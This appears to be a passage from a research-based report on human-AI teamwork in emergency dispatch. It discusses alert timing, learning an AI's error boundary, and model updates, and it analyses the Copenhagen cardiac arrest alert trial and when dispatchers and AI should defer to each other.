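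The order of messages matters as well. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, had people use an AI's advice to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Participants who first saw the weather, the satellite positions and the angle of entry made better judgements both before and after the AI's advice. They also better recognised the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. But the participants were members of the public with no time limit, and an emergency AI can seldom delay its advice until a responder has studied the background.

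One good time for an AI teammate to brief responders is before the patient arrives. HospiMedica's *AI Analysis of EMS Calls Aids Pediatric Trauma Decision-Making* describes a June 2026 study of 133 cases in which a language model summarised ambulance crews' calls to the hospital and recommended how large a trauma response to prepare. The summaries were about 80% shorter than the transcripts. When clinicians' first decision was wrong, seeing the model's output tripled the odds that they would correct it. For example, if 10% would have corrected the mistake anyway, 25% would do so after seeing the output. The net benefit also depends on how often the output persuades clinicians to abandon a correct decision.

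### What a message costs

Even good guidance draws attention away from the incident. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) tracked the eye movements of 13 people from a university as they played a rescue game. Players moved through rooms on a grid, avoiding fires and looking for victims whose health declined with every step. Each person played three rounds of up to 15 minutes, two of them with help from a language model. When players pressed a key, the game showed the victims' health for five seconds and the model gave guidance on where to go.

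With the model's help, players rescued more victims per step and scored more points, but they did not save significantly more victims in total. The scoring helps explain this, because players earned 10 points for a live victim but lost 10 for a decoy and 20 for a dead victim, so they could improve their scores just by avoiding bad choices. The model also had health information that the game otherwise hid, so the experiment can't separate the value of its advice from the value of that information.

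Players with guidance spent more time looking at the chat window and less at the game. The shift away from the game was smaller among "experts", who also moved their eyes around more when they had guidance. Oveisi and Manjunatha conclude that experts kept checking the model's advice against the scene, while novices relied on it more passively. But the "experts" were participants who did better on tests of attention and visual search, not rescue professionals. Eye movements also can't show that someone is checking advice, and the researchers have yet to test how players respond to wrong guidance. The study is stronger evidence that guidance draws attention away from the game than that expertise reduces this effect.

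Fixed alarm thresholds handle this competition badly. Klein and colleagues note that an alarm that ignores context tends to sound too early and too often, or too late. A simple rule can take some of the context into account. Let *p* be the probability that a message will improve what the responder does, *s* the number of seconds that this would save, and *c* the number of seconds of attention that the message takes. The AI should interrupt only if:

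p × s > c

Suppose a spoken alert about gasping takes four seconds and would start compressions 60 seconds sooner if the dispatcher had missed the sign. If the chance that the dispatcher missed it is 50%, the expected saving is 30 seconds, and the AI should interrupt. If the chance is only 5%, the expected saving is three seconds, less than the alert takes, and a silent line on the screen is better. If the dispatcher is already counting compressions aloud, the alert has no value.

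This is only a starting point, because a second without compressions is worse than a second of distraction. The harder problem is estimating *p*, which depends on what the dispatcher has already noticed. The rule also leaves out the chance that unnecessary alerts will make people less likely to heed later ones.

### The cardiac arrest call with an AI listening

Suppose the dispatcher in the cardiac arrest call has an AI that transcribes the conversation, looks for signs of cardiac arrest and passes notes to the ambulance crew. When the daughter calls, a small label on the dispatcher's screen shows that transcription is on.

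The daughter gives her address, but the audio is unclear and she could be saying 15 or 50 Mill Lane. The AI sounds a short tone and displays both numbers with the words "ask again". The dispatcher asks, the daughter answers "fifteen", and the dispatcher repeats "one-five" until she confirms it. The screen now displays 15 Mill Lane as the address the crew will receive, so the dispatcher can see that the AI has registered the correction.

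The daughter then reports that her father won't wake up and is making gasping noises. The AI holds its alert for three seconds in case the dispatcher reacts. The dispatcher starts to ask about his medical history instead, so the AI sounds the tone again and shows a message: "Not awake, gasping. Possible cardiac arrest. Breathing not audible." The message gives the AI's reasons and what it can't hear, and is short enough to read in a moment. The dispatcher drops the question and tells the daughter to start compressions.

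While the dispatcher counts aloud, the AI stays silent. The daughter mentions between breaths that the front door is locked but the back door is open. The AI shows the dispatcher a note to the crew, "Front door locked, use back door", and the dispatcher has a few seconds to edit or cancel it but lets it send. The AI marks the note as delivered when it reaches the ambulance, but as confirmed only after the paramedic repeats "back door" over the radio and the dispatcher agrees.

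A minute later, the daughter drops the phone and the audio becomes too muffled to transcribe. The tone sounds at once, with the message "Audio lost, monitoring stopped", and the dispatcher knows not to expect any more warnings about the patient. The AI can still read the dispatch log, so it displays "No second ambulance requested". The dispatcher decides the crew will need one, sends it and radios the crew. The paramedic repeats the message back.

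## What must responders and an AI be able to predict about each other?

The AI in the cardiac arrest call waits three seconds before sounding its alert, in case the dispatcher reacts without help. A dispatcher who hears no tone and carries on is relying on the AI to have caught any problem. To predict each other well, the dispatcher has to know on which calls the AI tends to be wrong, and the AI has to estimate what the dispatcher knows, needs and is about to do.

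### Learning where an AI goes wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI's error boundary as a function that marks each case true if the AI gets it right and false if it doesn't. A user's mental model of the AI is a similar function that marks the cases where the user trusts the AI. Where the two functions differ, the user either accepts a wrong answer or overrides a right one. The functions may differ because the user and the AI have different information. For instance, a distortion in the audio that the dispatcher can't hear may cause the software to make an error.

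People often start with the wrong expectations of an AI. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how well a partner had done on the same set. Those who got no feedback expected an AI to get three more questions right than they did, but another person to get only 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics. Feedback corrected much of this within four to six sets, though people still rated accurate AIs slightly above equally accurate humans after sixteen sets. A dispatcher who expects an AI to be about equally good at everything has little reason to look for its error boundary.

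Bansal and colleagues tested how well people learn to predict an AI's errors. Online workers watched objects pass on an assembly line and decided whether to accept a verdict from an AI called Marvin or have the right answer computed for them. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. Workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

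In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override it on those too. After another mistake on a red one, the worker realised that colour didn't matter, and made few errors after about 45 rounds. Across the experiment, workers scored higher when one rule described Marvin's errors than when it took two, and lower when the objects had more visible features.

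Workers could also learn a fuzzy boundary if the errors stayed on one side of it. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of small circles and nothing else, the share of workers making the best choice rose over time. When Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, the share stayed close to half. Part of the reason may be that workers had less to gain, since accepting a verdict on those other objects now earned an average of one cent instead of four. The researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

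A dispatcher should therefore learn more easily that an AI fails on noisy lines than that it does somewhat worse on them and occasionally fails elsewhere. But Marvin's users found out after every choice whether they had been right. A dispatcher may never hear what the crew found, and can't learn from experience when the AI fails unless the service reports outcomes back.

Developers can also tell responders directly where an AI is and isn't reliable. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes showing users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. In a dispatch centre, a description might be "misses one address in five when the caller is in a moving car". To use it, dispatchers would need to recognise during a call that the caller is in a moving car, and someone would need to have tested the AI on enough such calls to know the figure.

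### When an update moves the errors

Suppose an AI classifies 100 emergency calls and gets 90 right. All ten errors fall among the 20 calls with noisy lines. The dispatcher is right 80% of the time on any kind of call and has learned to take over only the noisy ones. The AI gets all 80 clear calls right and the dispatcher gets 16 of the 20 noisy ones right. Together they get 96 right, compared with 90 for the AI alone and 80 for the dispatcher alone.

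An update then raises the AI's accuracy to 93% but spreads its errors evenly across all calls. The dispatcher still trusts the AI on clear lines, where it now gets about 74 of 80 right. The team's total falls to about 90.

| AI version and dispatcher's habit | Clear calls right (of 80) | Noisy calls right (of 20) | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI; dispatcher takes noisy calls | 80 | 16 | 96 |
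| Update with errors spread evenly; same habit | 74.4 | 16 | 90.4 |
| Update with errors spread evenly; AI handles every call | 74.4 | 18.6 | 93 |
| Update that only fixes three noisy calls; same habit | 80 | 16 | 96 |

The dispatcher can recover some of the loss by leaving every call to the new AI, which brings the total to 93. That is still lower than before the update, because the dispatcher can no longer use noise to tell which calls need a person. With errors spread evenly, the AI would need to reach 96% on its own to match the old team. The update in the last row also gives the AI 93% accuracy, but it does not lower the team's total.

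*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should make updates compatible with what users have come to expect. One measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The update with evenly spread errors keeps about 84 of the old version's 90 correct answers, so it scores 93%. The update that only fixes noisy calls keeps all 90 and scores 100%. Bansal and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which a more accurate but less compatible update made teams perform worse. They recommend training the AI with a penalty for new errors in cases where users have learned to trust it, and accepting a small loss of accuracy if the team benefits overall.

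The example assumes that the dispatcher notices nothing. A good briefing could shorten the bad period, but it couldn't make scattered errors easy to spot. Compatibility is also a drawback when it preserves old errors. If the old AI did badly with certain accents and dispatchers never noticed, an update that repeats those errors would be perfectly compatible. Services should therefore ask which kinds of call an update gets wrong that the old AI got right, as well as how many.

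Researchers have tested few of these questions with realistic errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compare different patterns of AI error. Responders may find it especially hard to learn when a language model will make errors, because it can give different answers to the same input.

### Giving an AI a model of the people

To predict a teammate, an AI needs to represent what that person knows and intends. The framework that Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams published in 2017 does this with explicit statements about each member's abilities, role, knowledge and goals. Rules update the statements as members act and communicate. In a dispatch centre, the rules might say that a crew that has read back a note knows what it says, and that a crew that knows the front door is locked will go to the back. If a crew read back a note about the locked door, the software could then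 infer that they will go to the back and don't need a second message.

People can inspect and correct such rules, but somebody has to write them, and emergencies create situations that no rule covers. In 2020, Gervits and colleagues tested a version of the idea with simulated robots that helped a person maintain a virtual space station. Teams performed better when the robots had a shared mental model. But the robots shared it with each other, so the gain could have come from better coordination between them rather than from better prediction of the person.

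DARPA, the US defence research agency, studied a harder version of the problem in its ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams). Teams of three people searched a damaged building for victims in the video game Minecraft, while software tried to infer their beliefs and predict their actions. In one study, researchers gave teammates different keys to the markers they could leave for one another, so a marker that meant "victim here" to one player could mean something else to another. The software had to infer what each player believed from their behaviour. Later studies used AI advisers that sent players suggestions as they worked.

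This programme produced the software, described earlier, that detects rescuers' false beliefs. Like programs that infer misaligned plans from people's actions, it benefits from a small world in which the designers know every belief a player could plausibly hold, whereas a caller's daughter could believe almost anything about her father's condition.

### How well do language models predict people?

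Language models don't need a list of possible beliefs to predict what a person is thinking. Chen and colleagues tested how well six models predict without one, using their ALMANAC dataset, which records what people were thinking as they described or drew a route. They asked the models to predict each person's next action and state of mind.

The person drawing could send a message, draw, erase, undo or start again. GPT-5.5, the best model not trained on the dataset, predicted which of these came next 56% to 59% of the time. Adding the person's own account of what they had been thinking raised its accuracy by only about two percentage points. An AI told what a dispatcher was thinking might therefore still predict the dispatcher's next move poorly.

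The AI models predicted the state of mind of the person drawing much better than that of the person giving directions. People had labelled whether they thought their partner understood them. GPT-5.5 chose the right label 70% to 75% of the time for the person drawing, but only about 36% of the time for the person giving directions. The most common label, that the partner understood and was aligned, made up about 65% of the labels in the test sessions. A program that always chose it might have beaten GPT-5.5 at predicting direction-givers' labels, although the 65% covers both roles. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the dataset reached 84% for people drawing, but less than 50% for people giving directions.

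Chen and colleagues suggest that people giving directions do more planning and monitoring that never shows up in the conversation. A dispatcher coaching a caller has a similar role, so AI may find it hardest to predict the person it most needs to support. The models' task in the test was also easier than it would be in service, because they could see the labels that the person had chosen earlier. The test used only six of the 25 sessions, so the figures are rough.

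An AI also has to notice when people need something they haven't asked for. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small simulated teams. Some tasks contained a need that was no one's job to meet, such as a struggling colleague or unassigned work. In a closer study of six models, the model had never noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. Models acted in 73 of the 76 runs where they did notice it.

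Three of the models took the initiative less often when they were busy. They did so in 92% of runs on quiet days, but only 72% on days when they had their own work and routine messages kept arriving. Emergencies are busy, so the quiet-day figure is the wrong one to plan on. However, the models' teammates were scripts and other language models, and human teammates might make their needs easier or harder to notice.

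A colleague would also struggle to predict which needs each model would miss. In one task, a colleague's surgery list put a patient with a latex allergy fourth, when the unit's rules required him to go first. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list and had him moved, but GPT-6 Astra never opened it. In another task, a colleague on leave had an order to place before a price rise. GPT-6 Astra placed the order, while Claude Opus 5.5 protected only its own orders. Both models could do both tasks when given all the facts.

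### Which predictions help the team?

*Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) describes an experiment in which people used AI advice to make decisions on a map. It tested the effects of both the person's model of the AI and the AI's model of the person. The preliminary results suggest that the two have different benefits. People with incomplete models of both the task and the AI scored about 22% lower than those with complete models, while people who lacked only part of the task model scored about 13% lower. When the AI had no model of the user, scores did not fall significantly, but people took about eight seconds longer and made five more mouse clicks.

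So people who understood the AI could make up for its failure to take account of them, but doing so took more time and effort. That may be acceptable in an office, whereas eight seconds in a cardiac arrest is about fifteen chest compressions. However, the AI's "model of the user" consisted only of whether it aimed for the team's score or its own. It didn't have to work out what anyone knew, which is the difficult part in a real incident.

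Narayanan and Feigh studied what people gain from understanding AI teammates. They recruited eighty people online to manage relief after a simulated storm. One AI agent suggested where to put food and another where to put a generator. Each agent also merged maps of flooding and no-go areas into a summary map. For half the participants, both agents merged the maps in the same way, so both summary maps had the same mistake on six of the twelve tasks. For the other half, the agents' maps could conflict, but a correct one was available. Within each half, the researchers gave some participants a *team model* by briefing them on how the agents behaved.

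Briefed participants decided faster, opened fewer sources of information and agreed with the AI more often. The briefing made no difference to scores when the agents were consistent with each other, but unbriefed participants scored significantly higher when the agents conflicted. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the briefing gave people an illusion of understanding, while unbriefed participants saw the conflict and checked more carefully.

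The researchers also report that only briefed participants improved significantly over the twelve tasks when the agents conflicted, and they expect a team model to help in the longer run. The evidence for this is weak. Briefed participants gained about 1.0 points per task and the others about 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.4, so the two rates could easily be the same. Briefed participants also followed the AI more often, but they were no better at judging when to follow it.

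This complicates the earlier finding that incompatible models harm a team. The conflicting agents resembled pair B in the ten-question example, whose disagreement exposes a mistake. When the consistent agents, like pair A, were both wrong, the manager had no correct map to use. Emergency services should probably not remove every difference between two AI tools, since a visible disagreement may be the only warning a dispatcher gets. They should also follow a briefing with practice on cases where the AI fails, and check that dispatchers catch the failures.

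### How much prediction is enough?

An AI that acts on a guess about a person can do worse than one that makes no guess. Suppose a correct guess gains the team *G* seconds and a wrong one costs it *L* seconds. If the guess is right with probability *a*, acting on it pays only if:

a > L ÷ (G + L)

The alert about gasping takes four seconds of the dispatcher's attention and starts compressions 60 seconds sooner if the dispatcher has missed the sign. If the AI stays silent because it infers that the dispatcher has noticed, the team saves four seconds when the AI is right and loses 56 (60 minus the four saved) when it is wrong. The AI should therefore stay silent only if it is more than 93% sure that the dispatcher has noticed. By contrast, an AI might open the protocol it expects the dispatcher to want next. If that saves five seconds when the AI is right and wastes one second when it is wrong,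 the AI needs to be right only 17% of the time.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) reports this pattern in simulations. In one, a coordinator inferred the hidden preferences of twelve workers and then assigned them jobs. If a bad assignment only wasted a turn, the coordinator had to be right about 66% of the time to do better than leaving the workers alone. The threshold rose to 78% if a bad assignment also took the worker out of action for several turns. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players rely on each other's hints, the required accuracy rose from 62% when the team could survive several mistakes to 85% when one mistake could end the game.

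The direction of an error can matter more than how often it happens. In a third simulation, a planner that underestimated its teammates' strength sent too many of them to a job, which wasted effort but never caused the job to fail, whereas overestimating their strength did cause failures. Similarly, an AI that underestimates what a dispatcher knows will distract and annoy them with repetition, but one that overestimates it will leave out something they need. Designers should therefore require stronger evidence for the AI to assume that a dispatcher already knows something than to assume that they may not.

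For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor test of whether an AI is ready to act on its guesses. Beaumaster and Schrater's simplest programs were right about workers' preferences only 42% to 53% of the time, yet acting on their guesses helped in 33 of 35 cases, because they rarely made the harmful kind of error. In Hanabi, some language models passed a simple accuracy threshold but still made the team do worse.

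Shared errors explain much of this. In Hanabi, one player can often make up for another's misreading of a teammate, but not if everyone misreads that teammate in the same way. The weakest of the five language models misread 32% of the teammates it had evidence about, and the strongest misread 11%. If three copies of a model made independent errors, all three would misread the same teammate about 3.4% of the time for the weakest model and 0.15% for the strongest. The observed rates were 16% and 9%. Three copies of the strongest model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent observers. A centre that uses a second copy of its AI to check the first one's reading of a dispatcher would therefore gain very little.

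The language models also guessed when they had no evidence. Each Hanabi player interpreted hints by one of two conventions, and anyone giving a hint had to use the receiver's. About a quarter of the players had not yet received a hint, so their actions could not reveal their convention. For those players, the models mostly named whichever convention the instructions listed first. When Beaumaster and Schrater had the team treat these players' conventions as unknown instead, the team never did worse. The equivalent in a dispatch room would be an AI that sounds its alert for a dispatcher it has never worked with, and starts to withhold alerts only after it has seen how that dispatcher responds to gasping.

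## When should responders defer to an AI, and when should it defer to them?

To defer is to let another party's judgement replace one's own in a decision. For example, a dispatcher who thinks a caller's father has fainted may see an AI alert for cardiac arrest and have a few seconds to decide whether to believe it. In the main field experiment on such alerts, a randomised trial in Copenhagen, the alerts made no clear difference to whether dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests. The trial's figures also suggest that dispatchers can have good reasons to ignore an AI even when it detects more arrests than they do.

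### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listened to emergency calls from September 2018 to the end of 2019. It turned speech into text and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second from everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the probability rises when the caller says the patient is unconscious, and a mention of blue lips then triggers the alert. The developers made the software ignore background noise because passing buses and dragged chairs sounded too much like gasping, so it could detect gasps only if the caller described them.

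Each time the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other, the system recorded the time of the alert but didn't show it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), which Blomberg co-wrote, says that dispatchers first asked again whether the patient was conscious and breathing.

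The trial randomised 5,242 calls, most of which turned out not to be cardiac arrests. The researchers excluded those from the main comparison, along with arrests where someone had started resuscitation before calling and a few other groups, leaving 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
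| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). The counts are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven percentage points, so the alerts may have helped a little. The trial was designed to detect a gain of ten points, but it had almost no chance of finding one because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests. Even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points.

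Recognition was so high because the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, which were evidently also easier for dispatchers to recognise. Among all 1,110 arrests in the calls the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the software 85.0%. Seeing an alert hardly sped dispatchers up. They recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with about 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden.

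Blomberg and colleagues say that they should have trained dispatchers more, and that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and then done better on calls without them, which would hide some of the benefit. Amann and colleagues make the stronger claim that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts. That is hard to reconcile with the main result, since dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert. They may have recognised most of those 296 on their own.

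### Why ignoring an alert can be reasonable

Cardiac arrests are rare even on an emergency line. The software processed 169,049 calls, of which about 0.66% were arrests. Its specificity, the share of other calls that it correctly left alone, was 97.4%. That sounds high, but the remaining 2.6% is a share of a very large number. For every 10,000 calls, the results look like this:

| | Arrest | No arrest | Total |
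|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 56 | 258 | 314 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,676 | 9,686 |
| Total | 66 | 9,934 | 10,000 |

Only 56 of the 314 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 17.8%. When dispatchers themselves suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. For half its alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the software would need a specificity of about 99.4%, close to the dispatchers' 99.6%.

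The 17.8% figure overstates how often an alert is right when the dispatcher disagrees with it, because it includes arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the software had flagged, 22 with the alert on the screen and 32 with it hidden. The software also raised 4,283 false alerts, 1,519 of them on calls that received less than a full cardiac arrest response. So following the alert would have changed the response in roughly 1,570 cases, and the alert was right in 54 of them, or 3.4%.

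An AI designed to stay quiet once a dispatcher has recognised a cardiac arrest would lose most of its correct alerts. The correct alerts that remained would be the most useful ones, but only about one in 29 of all remaining alerts would be right, and the dispatcher might reasonably conclude that the software was useless.

Experience wouldn't easily correct that impression. Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, who each handled 10 to 20 arrests a year. During the 16-month trial they saw 2,581 alerts, or about 40 each. Only 22 of those could have corrected a missed arrest, so at least two-thirds of the dispatchers never saw such an alert. Dispatchers may also never have heard how those calls turned out.

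Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers ignored alerts partly because they had no way to judge them. Every alert looked the same because the screen didn't show which words had triggered it or how confident the software was, even though the software calculated a probability every second. A dispatcher might reasonably treat an alert at 60% differently from one that had only just crossed the threshold.

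One possible remedy is to highlight the phrases that contributed most to the alert. A dispatcher could then see that the software had reacted to "he's snoring," which had seemed unimportant a minute earlier, or to a remark about someone else. In some experiments, however, explanations did not make people more likely to follow an AI and made its errors harder to spot, possibly because people had too much to read. Nobody has shown that highlighted phrases would have made the Copenhagen alerts effective.

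### Is one more arrest worth 28 responses?

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have caught the 54 missed cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. Over the 16 months, that would have raised the number of ambulances travelling with lights and sirens by 2.7%, or about three a day.

Whether that is worth it depends on how many lives earlier recognition saves and how many the extra responses put at risk elsewhere. According to Zicari and colleagues, a patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation, and fewer than one in ten patients survive overall. If recognising an arrest during the call added five percentage points to the chance of survival, there would be between two and three more survivors among the 54 arrests, with about 560 extra responses for each additional survivor. The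 policy would then save lives overall if fewer than one in 560 of those responses led to a death elsewhere, for example by keeping a physician from another patient.

A city with spare ambulances could plausibly meet that condition, but one where calls already queue might not. The five-point gain may also be too high. Dispatchers in the trial gave CPR instructions in only about 70% of the arrests they recognised, so some of the additional patients would not have received compressions any sooner. A false alert may also lead a caller to give compressions to someone whose heart is beating. Prolonged compressions can injure such a patient, although Zicari and colleagues expect the patient to react.

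Dispatchers can't work this out during a call. They may not know whether the last physician-staffed vehicle is about to leave, and they shouldn't have to decide how many needless trips are acceptable to save one life. The service should decide that in advance and set the alert threshold accordingly. Dispatchers then need to know how often an alert is right when it contradicts them, what triggered the current one, and which kinds of call the software handles badly.

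A dispatcher can also respond to an alert by asking again about consciousness and breathing, which takes perhaps ten seconds. If dispatchers did this whenever an alert contradicted them, they would repeat the questions about 28 times for each additional arrest they caught. That would take under five minutes of talk, in place of 28 ambulance responses. They would catch fewer than 54 arrests, since some callers would insist again that the patient was breathing normally. Still, this looks like the better option, and it lets dispatchers defer to the software about which calls to recheck while still deciding what to send.

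Amann and colleagues also raise the possibility that patients would do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision. Based on the trial's figures, the software alone would miss about five fewer arrests per 10,000 calls than dispatchers alone, but raise about 219 more false alarms. Using the software alone would therefore be better only if one missed arrest were worse than about 44 false alarms.

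Dispatchers should be more cautious when the software gives no alert than when it gives one. It missed 15% of cardiac arrests, about 167 of 1,110. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024) report in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* that in 31% of the missed calls the caller described a different condition, in 28% the caller said the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier. The developers had trained the software only on Danish, and although it handled many calls in other languages, it failed on some. Dispatchers could also understand English or German, so a dispatcher speaking English with a caller should put little weight on the absence of an alert.

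The trial could not show whether dispatchers become less careful when the software gives no alert. Server problems kept the software from processing a quarter of all calls, and the system hid about half of its alerts, so dispatchers had little reason to draw conclusions from the absence of an alert. In routine service, where every alert appears, they might come to rely on that absence.

### When an AI should wait for a person

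Deference in the other direction matters once an AI can act for itself, for instance by sending an ambulance or transferring a caller. Asking a person first may prevent a mistake, but it takes time. The AI should wait if:

(chance the person is right − chance the AI is right) × cost of an error > cost of the delay

Suppose an AI has taken the call from Mill Lane and can't tell whether the caller said 15 or 50. It has a 90% chance of choosing the right house, and a dispatcher who listened to the recording would have a 96% chance. If sending the crew to the wrong house does 100 units of harm and each second of delay does 0.2, the mistake is as bad as a delay of a little over eight minutes. Asking the dispatcher reduces the expected harm from error by 0.06 × 100, or 6 units, which equals the harm from 30 seconds of delay. The AI should therefore ask if the dispatcher would take less than 30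 seconds to answer.

The answer is very sensitive to the numbers:

| Situation | AI right | Person right | Cost of an error | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 96% | 100 | 30 seconds |
| Clear line | 99% | 96% | 100 | None |
| Noisy line | 54% | 96% | 100 | 3.5 minutes |
| Mistake is easy to correct | 90% | 96% | 10 | 3 seconds |
| Mistake is hard to correct | 90% | 96% | 1,000 | 5 minutes |

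An AI that is right on 99% of clear calls and 54% of noisy ones is right on 90% overall if a fifth of its calls are noisy. If it used 90% for every call, it would wait up to 30 seconds for an answer on clear calls, where asking doesn't help, and give up after 30 seconds on noisy ones, where it should wait minutes. The rule therefore needs the probability that the AI is right on the particular call.

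That probability also has to be well calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in about 90% of the cases where it estimates a 90% chance. An AI that is right 80% of the time but estimates 97% will never ask the dispatcher for help, even when it needs it, because it rates itself as more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven of them developed a model and tested it on past data from the same source, but none of those 11 assessed calibration. A service that wanted to use the waiting rule with one of those models would have to measure its calibration first.

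The person may also not answer. Suppose a dispatcher replies after ten seconds if free and not at all if busy. If the AI waits the full 30 seconds, asking gains 4 units when the dispatcher replies (6 for the better answer, minus 2 for the delay) and loses 6 when no reply comes, so it is worth asking only if the chance of a reply is above 60%. If the AI gives up after ten seconds, it loses only 2 units when no reply comes, and the threshold falls to about 33%. An AI should therefore set its deadline by how quickly people usually reply, and services should decide beforehand what the AI does when the deadline passes.

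Assigning a single figure to the harm of an error works badly for acts that nobody can undo. If an AI wrongly tells a caller that no ambulance is needed and ends the call, the caller may not ring back. The harm could be so great that almost any wait is worthwhile, and a small mistake in estimating the probabilities could lead to it. Always requiring a person's approval for such acts is safer than calculating when to ask for it. By contrast, a dispatcher can recall an ambulance. Intrado's principle requires a person to expressly approve both sending an ambulance and closing a case, although delay is the main danger in the first and error in the second.

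Often the AI can act on part of a decision while it waits for an answer about the rest. For example, it could send the crew towards Mill Lane at once and ask the dispatcher about the house number while they drive. The rule applies only to the part of a decision that can't proceed without an answer.

The rule also assumes that every second of delay does equal harm, but in a cardiac arrest the first few minutes matter most and little can be gained after about fifteen. It treats all errors as equally bad too. In Copenhagen, the software was more often right about patients in cardiac arrest, and dispatchers were more often right about everyone else, so "the chance of being right" has no single value. A service would have to weigh missed arrests and needless responses separately. An AI should also refuse some unsafe requests, no matter who makes them.

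The rule works best when the person brings something the AI lacks. Zicari and colleagues report that the Copenhagen dispatchers and software missed the same patients, although the software missed fewer. By contrast, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a Swedish study of 851 recorded arrest calls in which the model recognised 52 arrests that dispatchers had missed, and dispatchers recognised 38 that the model had missed. The two were about equally good overall, so neither should have routinely deferred to the other, but a second opinion from either was worth having.

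### Evidence since the trial

Few researchers have tested such systems on live calls since then. Lee and colleagues found only two randomised trials, including the one in Copenhagen. The other tested software that helped decide which lower-priority patients should get an ambulance first during shortages. The reviewers found no consistent improvement in dispatch outcomes across the two trials. They judged one to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about bias in the other.

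The base-rate problem can return in stroke detection. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a Norwegian model that combines the transcript of a call with the patient's medical history and prescriptions. The model detected 81.0% of strokes and correctly cleared 79.6% of other calls. It also identified 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

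Strokes made up 23% of the calls in that test, and about 54% of the model's positive results were correct. The same centre receives about 56,000 calls a year, and its operators were the first to assess roughly 415 stroke patients a year, less than 1% of calls. At that rate, only about 3% of positive results would be correct. Iversen and colleagues have not yet tuned the model's threshold. A stricter threshold would raise that percentage but miss more strokes.

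*Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* (2025) reports that a Danish model detected 63.0% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for call takers, and that 24.9% of its positive results were correct, compared with 17.1% of theirs. Call takers who deferred to it would therefore avoid the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms seen in Copenhagen. This strengthens the case for deference, although about three-quarters of the model's alerts would still be wrong, and Copenhagen's experience suggests that a model that performs well on calls won't necessarily help dispatchers.

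Responders can also defer to an AI on just one task within a call. The Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* (2026) describes software that coaches people through resuscitation. When its developers compared it with dispatchers on recorded 911 calls, it did better in every comparison, particularly in explaining how deep and fast to press. A dispatcher might sensibly leave the counting and reminders to such a tool while continuing to judge whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. But a recording can't show how a frightened caller would respond to the software, and callers may also follow poor instructions from an AI.

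### Seattle's prompts

Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since December 2023. The software comes from Corti, a Danish company whose cardiac arrest detection had already been studied in Denmark. Seattle uses its live prompts to divert calls rather than to detect cardiac arrest. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that the software analyses every 911 medical call and displays a message when it calculates that the caller should go to a nurse line in Texas instead of getting an ambulance right away.

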